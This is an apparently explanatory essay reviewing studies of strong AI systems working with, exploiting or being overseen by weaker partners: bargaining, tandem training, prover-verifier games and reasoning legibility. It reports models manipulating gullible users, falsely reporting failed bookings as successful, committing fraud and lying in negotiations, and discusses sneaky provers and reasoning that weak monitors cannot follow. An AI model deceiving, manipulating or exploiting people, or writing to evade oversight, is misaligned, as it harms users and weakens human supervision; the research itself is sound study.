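An AI that can predict a person's mistakes can use those predictions to help or exploit them. Suppose an AI can send a customer a short contract or a long one. Both contain a clause that requires her to pay the seller $10 unless she strikes it out. The AI predicts that she will overlook the clause 5% of the time in the short contract and 40% of the time in the long one, so her expected loss is $0.50 with the short contract and $4 with the long one. An AI working for her would send the short contract, while an AI working for the seller would use the same prediction to choose the long one.

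The seller's AI would still favor the long contract if it cared a little about the customer. If it values a dollar of hers k times as much as a dollar of the seller's, the long contract raises its reward by 3.5(1 − k), which is positive whenever k is below 1.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of the reward directly. They trained two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to play simple games repeatedly. One copy was an ordinary learner that treated the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. The other, the shaper, learned from longer stretches of play, so its training reflected how its own behaviour changed the learner's.

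One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and got 1 point each per round. The table shows what happened when a shaper replaced one of them.

| Game | Shaper | Learner | Two ordinary learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 each |
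| Prisoner's dilemma, with a higher reward to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1.00 each |
| Stag hunt, where the best outcome needs both players | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1.30 each |

The learner's payoffs and the shaper's training method were the same in the first two rows, but changing the shaper's reward raised the learner's result from 0.10 to 2.86. In the first row, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually withdrew its cooperation.

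A more generous reward did not necessarily produce a better result. When Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points, the stable outcome was for the shaper to cooperate and the learner to defect. The learner was no weaker than the shaper as a model, only less farsighted, and each could only choose between two words. The results are good evidence that the reward can determine how an AI uses its influence, but we can learn little from them about how much influence a much stronger model would have.

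Instructions can have a similar effect to rewards. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets in which an expert seller, like a car mechanic, knows what the customer needs and the customer does not. People in such experiments cheat some of the time, but AI sellers cheated almost always or almost never, depending on their objective. Fraud often approached 100% both when they were told to pursue their own interest and when they had no stated objective. Even so, customers usually ended up better off than in the human markets, where prices were often much higher.

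### Did exploitation appear only because there were opponents?

A defender of the chess agents could reply that tricking the opponent is part of chess. They could add that an AI helping someone cook or write software has no opponent to trick, so the same methods would only help.

An experiment by Hamade and colleagues partly supports this. They made one version of Expector that looked ahead only as far as the opponents' reply, so it could set traps but not plan for its own junior. Another version assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' reply, so traps had no value in its calculations and it planned only for its own junior.

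| Version of Expector | Score against Leela's team |
|---|---|
| Tricking only | 62.5% |
| Helping only | 57.0% |
| Both | 66.5% |

Helping alone was enough to beat Leela's team, so the agents' advantage did not come only from exploitation. The helping-only version may have tricked the opposing junior by accident, but it was not designed to. Tricking gained more than helping did, and Hamade and colleagues suspect that it is easier because no one else moves between the senior setting a trap and the opposing junior's turn.

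A model can exploit people even when it isn't competing against them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, it advised users about problems such as drug use. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a gullible minority gave higher ratings when the model encouraged their habit. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they could not see the error.

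The model and its users were supposedly on the same side, but it was rewarded for their approval rather than their welfare. After training, such models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The researchers had written signs of gullibility into the users' descriptions, which probably made gullible users easier to identify than they would be in real life. Still, the reply about opponents holds only if the AI's reward matches what its partner needs.

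### Stronger models bargaining with weaker ones

Bargaining over a price is close to a zero-sum game, so it is a natural place to look for exploitation outside chess. The best test with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each gave an AI agent a $100 budget to trade belongings with the others, and no humans were involved once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

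For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so using the weaker agent cost a person roughly an eighth of the price. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The agents chose which deals to pursue, though, so some of the price gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

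The people with weaker agents did not appear to notice the loss. Participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they compared what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. But a user who sees only one market would find the loss even harder to detect, because she would not know what a better agent could have got.

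In two studies of simulated trades, weaker models lost more as sellers than as buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), models haggled over real products such as cars and houses. Weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less from the strong model DeepSeek-R1 than a second copy of it did, and weaker buyers paid it 1% to 2% more. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), models negotiated supply contracts. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when they swapped roles. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the seller to a GPT-5.2 buyer, the seller's side lost about 14% of the total gains from the deal. When it replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer from a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's side lost less than 3%. In Anthropic's market, however, Opus's advantage was about the same in both roles.

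Expector worked out its partner's weaknesses, but neither simulation shows that the stronger model did. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller mainly by holding out longer. Some weak models also harmed their users even when no stronger model exploited them. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between copies of the same model, the weakest group agreed 19% of the time to contracts that lost money for one side, although their instructions forbade it. In the haggling study, weak buyers sometimes revealed their budget and then paid more than the list price.

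Greater capability also does not guarantee a better deal. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's leading model in the study, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to leading models from OpenAI and Google. Each side's instructed level of patience mattered more than which model it used. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while simpler programs that calculated their expected gains bargained much harder. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents' profits in a prediction market were more closely related to their capability relative to other agents than to their absolute capability.

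### People on the weaker side

The clearest evidence about people comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which business students negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When they bargained over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the available gains and the students took 39.7%. In a hiring negotiation, where both sides could gain by trading off salary against other terms, the students took 53.8%, a lead too small to be significant.

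The contrast fits the idea that a strong model does more harm when one side's gain is the other's loss. But the students had extra coaching just before the hiring task, so the payoffs may not be the only cause. In negotiations between models, lying was often more common when price was the only issue. According to an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate was 50% in those negotiations and 23% when there were several issues. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share.

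An AI can also use its knowledge of people's lapses to protect them from a seller. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which contracts included an optional extra that customers had to cancel before a deadline. The simulated renters read the terms on most days but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. With an assistant that could cancel for them, the figure was 97%.

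Including the benefit of always securing a car, the assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers did not react and $8.70 when sellers could change their prices and fees. There was little sign that sellers recovered the difference from people without an assistant, whose spending rose by only $0.40 a day, with an uncertainty interval from a fall of $0.60 to a rise of $1.30.

This is evidence that the weaker side doesn't always lose out, though every renter and seller in the market was a language model. Real shoppers rarely read such terms, so they might be easier to exploit. Sellers could also defeat the assistants by accepting cancellations only by phone, in which case renters with an assistant cancelled in time on at most 13% of rentals.

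## Can a strong language model stay easy for a weaker one to follow?

Training a language model only on whether its answers are correct gives it no incentive to reach them in a way that others can follow. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, propose creating that incentive by having the model write each answer jointly with a weaker model during training, much as the chess programs shared their games with Maia. They count a strong model's solution as intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker one can take over at random points without ruining the solution, a property they call handoff robustness.

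### A handoff that fails and one that works

West and colleagues give the example of proving that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. A senior that knows advanced mathematics might begin by defining the generating function

A(x) = Σ k xᵏ,

an infinite series in which the number multiplying xᵏ is k. This is a correct start. To finish the proof, however, the junior has to know that dividing A(x) by 1 − x turns those numbers into running totals. It then has to work out which number multiplies xⁿ in x/(1 − x)³. A junior that has never met the method is stuck after one line.

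The senior could instead begin a proof by induction, noting that both sides equal 1 when n = 1. The junior then has to show that if the formula holds for one value of n, it also holds for the next. That takes one line of school algebra:

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2.

The senior could complete either proof by itself, so a reward for its solo results gives it no reason to prefer the second.

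### How tandem training works

Tandem training changes how the model produces its practice answers:

1. Both models receive the same problem.
2. Before each word, a coin toss decides which of them writes it. Both then continue from the shared text.
3. When the answer is complete, a program checks whether the final result is correct.
4. If it is, training makes the senior more likely to write answers like it. The junior stays frozen.

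During training, an answer that confuses the weaker model will tend to lead to the wrong result, so nobody has to define clear writing or list how the two models differ. After training, the stronger model works alone.

Suppose that a senior working alone gets 90% of problems right in a private style and 85% in a plain one. In a joint answer, control passes to the junior eight times. After each handoff, the junior avoids a fatal mistake 85% of the time in the private style and 98% of the time in the plain style. The joint success rates are then about

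0.90 × 0.85⁸ ≈ 25% for the private style, and

0.85 × 0.98⁸ ≈ 72% for the plain style.

Ordinary training would push this senior towards the private style, and tandem training would push it towards the plain one.

### Private notation in school arithmetic

West and colleagues first tried the method on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school arithmetic word problems, using versions of Llama-2-7b, a small, older Meta model. The senior was trained on the dataset's worked solutions, which repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. The junior was the standard chat version of the same model, which does not use the brackets.

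Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's answers contained the brackets, but after 20 updates none did. The senior's accuracy fell from 39% to 33% over the same period and later settled at around 30%, still above the junior's 24%.

The researchers also trained the senior in the same way without a junior. The brackets stayed in 99% of its answers, so sharing the work is what had removed them. But accuracy fell here too, from 40% to 34%, which suggests that the junior did not cause the drop. West and colleagues suspect the cause was their simple learning method, which discarded wrong answers and so gradually shifted the training towards easier problems. When they penalized the senior for wrong answers and gave the junior's words less weight, accuracy stayed at around 40% and the brackets still disappeared.

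This is good evidence that a senior can adapt to a junior quickly and easily, but much weaker evidence that the senior became clearer. The brackets are easy to read, and a person checking the arithmetic might even prefer to keep them. In another test, the senior received its questions in English while the junior worked in Serbian. Within 50 updates, the senior was answering in Serbian, which would not help an English-speaking supervisor. Tandem training makes a model easier to follow for the junior it trains with, so the choice of junior matters a great deal.

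There is also a simpler explanation for some of the change. In the main experiments, each update raised the probability of every word in a correct joint answer, including the words the junior had written. The senior may therefore have changed partly by learning to copy the junior, and not only because private notation led to failed answers.

### Competition mathematics

Jiao and colleagues applied tandem training to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way of teaching models to reason in which a program checks each final answer. They updated the senior only on the words it had written itself, which ruled out direct copying. Their ordinary RLVR model was the senior mentioned earlier that kept 94.3% of its solo score when it took turns writing steps with a junior. Tandem RLVR started from the same model and used the same problems and reward.

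The junior was again an earlier version of the senior, so the two started with no differences in skill or style. This isolates how training changes a model's compatibility with a weaker partner. It also makes the task easier than most real handoffs, since the senior only has to remain understandable to the model it used to be. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) found that models could often continue the partial reasoning of a stronger model from the same family, but less reliably when the families differed, which gives some reason to expect that handoffs between unrelated models would be harder.

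The scores below are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, averaged over four sets of competition and university-level problems.

| How the senior trained | Senior alone | Senior and junior | Share of solo score kept | Junior's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary RLVR, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
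| Weak penalty for differing from the junior | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| Strong penalty for differing from the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem RLVR | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

The tandem-trained senior was about as good alone as the ordinary one, and it scored almost as well when the junior wrote every other step. But the ordinary senior already did well with its junior, so tandem training improved the pair's score by only 2.3 points. A paired test on three of the four problem sets suggests the improvement is real (p = 0.01). The improvement was 1.6 points when a coin toss decided who wrote each step and the models had eight attempts.

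The last column measures how predictable the senior's reasoning was to the junior. It is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the junior gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) the senior wrote. A value of 0.129 corresponds to a typical probability of 87.9%, and 0.118 to 88.9%. This change is small, and stopping ordinary training early made the senior even more predictable but lowered its solo score.

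Jiao and colleagues found that the improvement was concentrated in steps that make sense only in light of earlier ones, such as "So L=3 works." The openings of these steps were clearly less surprising to the junior after tandem training, while steps that stood on their own showed almost no difference. The tandem-trained senior also used more connecting phrases, such as "This gives", while the ordinary one used more headings and bold labels. The connecting phrases would probably be more useful to a partner who has to pick up an argument halfway through.

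### Why a direct penalty did not work as well

If the aim is to keep the senior close to the junior, it seems simpler to penalise it for moving away. Jiao and colleagues tried this with the same measure of difference that kept the Diplomacy agents close to human play. The senior practised alone and maximised

E[ r ] − β D(π_senior ‖ π_junior),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, D adds up how far the two models' predictions differ along the senior's answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.001, the senior was no better a partner than under ordinary training. With β at 0.1, it kept 98% of its solo score in a pair, but that score had fallen by more than five points, and the pair did worse than any other in the table.

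The penalty depends on how likely the junior is to write the same words, but what matters is whether the junior can continue from them. Suppose the senior finds a neat substitution that the junior would try only once in a thousand attempts but could easily finish. If the senior is nearly certain to write it, this adds about log 1000, or 6.9, to D. If the senior instead starts guessing at a value, as the junior often does, the penalty is close to zero even if the junior then gets stuck. Tandem training would favour the substitution and discourage the guessing, because its reward depends on what happens after the junior takes over.

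In Diplomacy, the penalty worked well because a player's habits were what others needed to predict. In mathematics, a model may have to depart from its old habits to solve harder problems. However, Jiao and colleagues tried only two values of β, one a hundred times the other, and a value in between might have done better than either.

### How the senior could avoid its partner

A senior model that gets more reward when it works alone has an incentive to keep control. If control could pass only at the end of a sentence, the senior could write one very long sentence so that the junior never gets a turn. Its training would then revert to ordinary RLVR, with no reward for being easy to follow.

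Jiao and colleagues therefore let control pass at every new word. In a 200-word answer in ordinary prose, control then switches about 100 times, and the senior could prevent this only by leaving out the spaces between words. They didn't switch at every token because tokens are often fragments of words, and two models that each wrote half of a word would produce nonsense.

A long mathematical formula may contain no spaces, so the senior could have learned to avoid switches by writing one. To prevent this, the researchers added another coin toss whenever 32 tokens had gone by without a new word. When they tested the finished models, they could safely switch at the end of whole steps, because the senior was no longer learning and could not adapt its writing to avoid the switches.

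### What a joint success proves

Jiao and colleagues caution that a correct joint answer does not show that the junior understood the senior's reasoning. The senior may have done the hard parts, or fixed the junior's mistakes when it regained control. The junior may have worked out its own part without using what the senior wrote.

Repair is a serious possibility, because models differ widely in how well they recover from someone else's mistakes. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted models mid-problem by inserting reasoning about an unrelated problem. On problems that all 15 models could reliably solve alone, the small Qwen3-1.7B still reached the right answer 98% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, the strongest of the 15 at mathematics, did so only 33% of the time. Tandem training gives a senior constant practice at recovering from a partner's errors, which could raise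 the pair's score even if the junior couldn't follow the senior at all.

One way to exclude repair is never to give control back to the stronger model. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) does this by cutting off a model's solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, then rewarding the model if a smaller one can finish it alone. The model trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a 3B version finished its solutions. The smaller model completed more of these partial solutions than it did after ordinary training, wherever they were cut, and the larger model's own accuracy on a standard test was slightly higher (77.0% against 76.2%). Late in ordinary training, the smaller model's success rate fell even though the larger model's accuracy held steady. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can become harder to follow without becoming more accurate.

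In some cases, this method led to lower accuracy than ordinary training. When Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model this way, it got 45% of the problems right, compared with 50% after ordinary training. A finisher from a different family also helped less. With a Llama model as the finisher, Qwen's accuracy was 74.0%, below the result of ordinary training.

A test of whether a weaker model can follow a stronger one must use problems that the weaker model cannot solve by itself, because otherwise it could succeed by working independently. Li and Goyal selected problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, then gave it between the first fifth and the first four fifths of a stronger model's correct reasoning. Even with this help, none of the ten models tested solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were hard for all of them. On their own lists of hard problems,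 the models solved between 20% and 35%. They did better at coding, but the stronger model's reasoning usually already contained the answer to those problems.

The weaker models had not been trained with the stronger ones, and none of the stronger ones had been trained to be easy to follow. Still, the results suggest that a weak model often cannot use good reasoning on the problems where it would help most. A high score for a tandem pair may come largely from problems the junior could solve alone.

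### Readable to whom?

Researchers also disagree about how easy current reasoning is to follow, mostly because they have different readers in mind. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the reasoning behind correct answers to difficult questions. Gemini scored the reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. The four other models, all from 2025, also scored at least 95% on both.

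In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead tested what weak models could do with such reasoning. They collected about 84,000 solutions from 12 open models, covering mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate science. Two small models received longer and longer portions of each solution and tried to complete it. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, with 81% of answers right, but ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped the small models.

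Both results can be true because GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely, and a capable reader can fill in steps that a small model needs to see. A developer who relies on a strong AI rater may therefore overestimate how well a weaker monitor, or a person without the relevant training, can follow the model's writing.

Greater skill did not always make reasoning harder to use. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models, and its reasoning helped the small models most. Across all the models, though, higher accuracy was weakly associated with less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39), and this barely changed when Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length. Longer reasoning generally helped the small models more, so developers, who pay for every token, may have to choose between making reasoning easier to follow and keeping costs down.

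A person who can follow every line may still misunderstand how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested 80 people on the reasoning two models wrote for easy school arithmetic. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences the model had depended on when it wrote a given sentence. The researchers knew the answer because they had deleted each earlier sentence in turn and had the model write the later one again. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

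However, this was a strange thing to ask, because someone could check the arithmetic perfectly and still fail the test. In one example, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which contains no mathematics. The experiment is good evidence that people cannot reconstruct a model's inner workings by reading its reasoning, but poor evidence that they cannot find its mistakes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise warns against mistaking a readable chain of thought for the process that produced the answer.

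The distinction matters for safety because a supervisor can decide whether a proof is valid from the proof alone, but to decide whether a model was planning to deceive her, she needs to know what influenced it. She may learn nothing about that from a clear proof.

### Can a weaker model catch the mistakes?

In tandem training, the junior model doesn't have to identify errors, only continue the work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had earlier built a method around checking, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model (the prover) writes solutions to school arithmetic problems, and a much smaller one (the verifier) estimates whether they are correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then train a new verifier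 on solutions of both kinds and repeat the process.

They also tested people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the large model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to judge. When it was trained with the game instead, people became faster and more accurate at judging its helpful solutions over successive rounds. This improvement is the best evidence here that writing for a small model can also make solutions easier for people to check. People also became worse at spotting the flaws in sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design problems.

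The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Solutions were also hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they could not rule out poor settings as the cause.

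The helpful prover was also less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid the tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their test, the solver got 57.0% right and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, while a single prover trained in the older way got 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

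Rewriting a solution can help a supervisor check the answer, but it doesn't make the solver's original reasoning any clearer. Tandem training aims to make the reasoning itself easier to follow, but the junior never practices with a senior that tries to mislead it. West and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning that is easier to continue could also be more persuasive when it shouldn't be, or help AI systems collude. A junior could also pass the handoff test by smoothly continuing a harmful plan that an overseer should have stopped.

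Roytburg and colleagues directly tested the link between continuing a solution and checking it. They planted a wrong answer partway through each solution, carried it through to the end, and had small models judge whether the solution was correct. They then compared the results with their earlier measure of how well small models could continue each large model's work.

In mathematics, the small model checked solutions better when the reasoning was easier to continue. The solutions it flagged were more often wrong (a correlation of 0.90), and it flagged more of the wrong ones (0.62). In the logic puzzles, reasoning that was easier to continue led to fewer false alarms, but the small model caught no more of the errors. In graduate science, how easy the reasoning was to continue had no relationship with how well the small model checked it, once the researchers allowed for length. They think this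 is because a small model can recheck a line of algebra but can't work out a chemistry fact it never learned.

Roytburg and colleagues warn that these are correlations across a dozen models, so making reasoning easier to continue might not make it easier to check. The pattern is still discouraging for oversight, because missed errors usually matter more than false alarms, and ease of continuation was linked to catching errors only in mathematics, where software can often do the checking.

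Tandem training has a similar limitation because it needs a way to score the finished answer. A person or another model would have to score a research plan, and the senior might then learn to write plans that please the judge.

Overseers also need to be able to change what a stronger model does. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual arrangement by training the weak model, which takes turns with a frozen copy of itself. A stronger model then replaces the copy, and the weak model steers it through ordinary text. The method is meant to make training cheaper, and it steers the strong model towards correct answers, so it remains unclear whether a weak model could steer a strong one away from behaviour the strong one was rewarded for.

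### No human juniors yet

Neither tandem study included people. Training with a human junior would be impractical. The selected Tandem RLVR model was trained for 120 steps, each with eight joint answers to each of 16 problems, so a person would have had to write about half the words in more than 15,000 solutions, switching in and out at random.

The chess researchers got around this by using Maia, a well-calibrated imitation of human players. Jiao and colleagues say that nothing comparable exists for general language models, and that this absence is what now limits the approach. In the meantime, they suggest training with a varied pool of juniors. That might prevent a senior from adapting to one partner's quirks, as West and colleagues' senior did when it switched to Serbian. But the juniors would still be language models, which may get stuck in different places from people.

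Testing people would be much easier than including them in training. Researchers could show them unfinished solutions from a tandem-trained model and an ordinary one, with errors planted in some, and ask them to finish the correct solutions and find the errors in the others. Tandem training might make solutions easier to finish without making errors easier to find.

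## Does the problem shrink as models grow more capable?

If general progress made models work well with weak partners, developers would have little reason to train them specially for it. Researchers have tested this by having language models share tasks with each other or with a person. In these experiments, the most capable models lose little performance when they work with a cooperative equal, but much more when the partner is weak or careless, or pushes for the wrong thing.

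### Half a map each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes. In the paired version, two models each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on every move, could exchange up to 50 messages, and had no instructions about how to describe a square. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the agreed route.

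A pair's score was

(a − b) / a,

where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

Each model also solved mazes alone, first with the full map and then with both half-maps. About a third of the models did clearly worse with the half-maps. Nearly all of them did even worse when they worked with a copy of themselves. A copy is as skilled as the original, so a gap in skill cannot explain this loss. In one game, a Grok 3 agent gave coordinates as row then column, while its copy gave column then row. The start and the goal each had a row number equal to their column number, so agreeing on those two squares did not reveal the mismatch.

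The study reflects the models of 2025, and one of them, GPT-5, had already almost closed the gap. It scored 0.99 with a copy of itself, and Davidson and colleagues traced its few failures to the program that read the answers. GPT-5 also lost very little in mazes with ten rows and columns. Smaller models that had learned by imitating larger ones lost the most.

When two models each have half a map, someone has to combine the halves, and the two models have to coordinate. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two difficulties using 32 kinds of task and 11 models. The tasks involved finding routes, relationships in networks or family trees, or puzzles with constraints, such as scheduling meetings. The table gives average scores for all 11 models.

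| | Routes | Relationships | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with the whole problem | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One model with both halves | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two copies with one half each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Share of the loss due to coordination | 85% | 86% | 80% |

The drop from the first row to the second is the loss from having to combine the information, and the drop from the second to the third is the loss from having to coordinate. In the route tasks, the first loss was 0.049 and the second was 0.273. The models could therefore combine the halves fairly well when they had both, but often failed to do so through conversation.

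Sun and colleagues report that the loss from working in pairs shrinks as models become more capable. The weakest models lost about half their solo score, while GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself. On the constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better in pairs than alone.

Sun and colleagues also recovered about 38% of the loss (±14 percentage points) by telling the models to give a source for every claim, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before accepting it. At least some of the loss therefore came from poor habits that instructions could correct.

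### Who speaks first

Davidson and colleagues also paired models of different strengths. One pair was o3, among OpenAI's strongest reasoning models at its release in 2025, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

| Opens the conversation | Replies | Score | Mazes fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

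The same two models did much better when o3 began. Its opening message set out a numbering scheme for the squares, confirmed the starting position, and asked for the missing parts of the map. GPT-4.1-mini's opening did little more than explain what the symbols meant. When GPT-4.1-mini began, o3 partly imitated it. o3 still suggested coordinates, but it proceeded one step at a time instead of trying to assemble the whole map.

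This led Davidson and colleagues to a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model starts a task and a weaker one continues it. In their test, o3 wrote only the opening message, and then a second copy of the weak model replaced it. That one message improved the score substantially. It could not have revealed the route, because o3 had seen only its own half of the map. Instead, it set up a working scheme for the conversation, which the weak models mostly just had to follow.

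They also tested whether o3 could help by replacing one of two weak models partway through their conversation. The later o3 joined, the less it helped. By then the weak models had often settled into vague descriptions and single steps, and o3 tended to adopt their style.

This matters for work with people because the person, who is often the weaker partner, usually writes the first message. Davidson and colleagues suggest teaching people to write better opening messages and building AI systems that first establish what a user needs, as a good librarian does. They did not test either idea, and the advantage of a strong opening may not generalize. When Sun and colleagues paired strong models with a weak one on their wider set of tasks, letting the strong model open did not consistently help.

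### Stronger models with the same weak partner

Most of the evidence from the mazes and puzzles comes from copies of one model working together. To test whether greater capability helps a model work with a weaker partner, we need to keep the weaker partner fixed and vary the stronger one. Sun and colleagues did this on a small scale with GPT-4.1-nano as the weaker partner. It scored only 0.352 when paired with a copy of itself.

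| Stronger model | With its own copy | With nano, stronger model opens | With nano, nano opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

When each model was paired with a copy of itself, GPT-5 outperformed DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.13. Its lead fell to less than 0.01, averaged over both orders, when each was paired with nano, a weak partner.

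All of these pairs scored closer to the strong model's level than to nano's, so a strong partner helps a weak one a great deal. But a stronger partner did not help more. Although nano held half of the information, it only had to copy out that half accurately for the stronger model to be able to solve the problem alone. A better partner might have got nano to do this. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three strong models and one weak one, with no reported uncertainty for these averages.

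Davidson and colleagues found a case in which the more capable model was the worse partner. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.84 with its own copy, compared with 0.76 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. When each opened a conversation with the weak Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Pro scored 0.54 and Flash scored 0.71. Pro tended to write short messages, which were enough for another Pro but not for Flash-Lite. When Flash-Lite opened, the scores were nearly equal (0.58 against 0.61). This resembles the chess result, where the best player was not the best teammate, although Pro and Flash are close in strength.

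### Teammates who cause trouble

The newest and largest test is the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Some of these researchers also worked on the study in which teams of models held back their expert member. The benchmark has 240 tasks adapted from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding tests. The tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, including refusing unsafe shortcuts, drawing out information and handling conflict.

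Each of the 19 models first attempted every task alone, with all the facts. The researchers then scored each model as a teammate only on the tasks it had solved alone, so a low score reflects poor teamwork more than a lack of ability. For most tasks, they ran one version with a cooperative team and another in which a teammate followed a script that created a problem. Three small language models were the other teammates.

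In one task, an expedition has to choose a field station before dark. A driver has heard a radio alert ordering people out of the stations below a dam. He assumes it refers to the power company's own stations and doesn't mention it. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that melting snow might raise the river and asked for news of river levels, which led the driver to mention the alert. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked only for general updates and sent the expedition to one of the stations below the dam.

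The driver counts as a weaker partner because he has the deciding fact but misjudges what it means. More capable models did much better on tasks of this type. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of them, while the seven models with downloadable weights passed 30%.

Every model scored lower when a teammate caused trouble. The drop ranged from 20.2 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 46.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wu and colleagues also separated the losses that occurred even in a calm team from those that occurred only when a teammate caused trouble.

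| Points lost, on tasks the model solved alone | In a calm team | Only with a troublesome teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading models | 3.2 | 25 |
| Seven models with downloadable weights | 17 | 42 |

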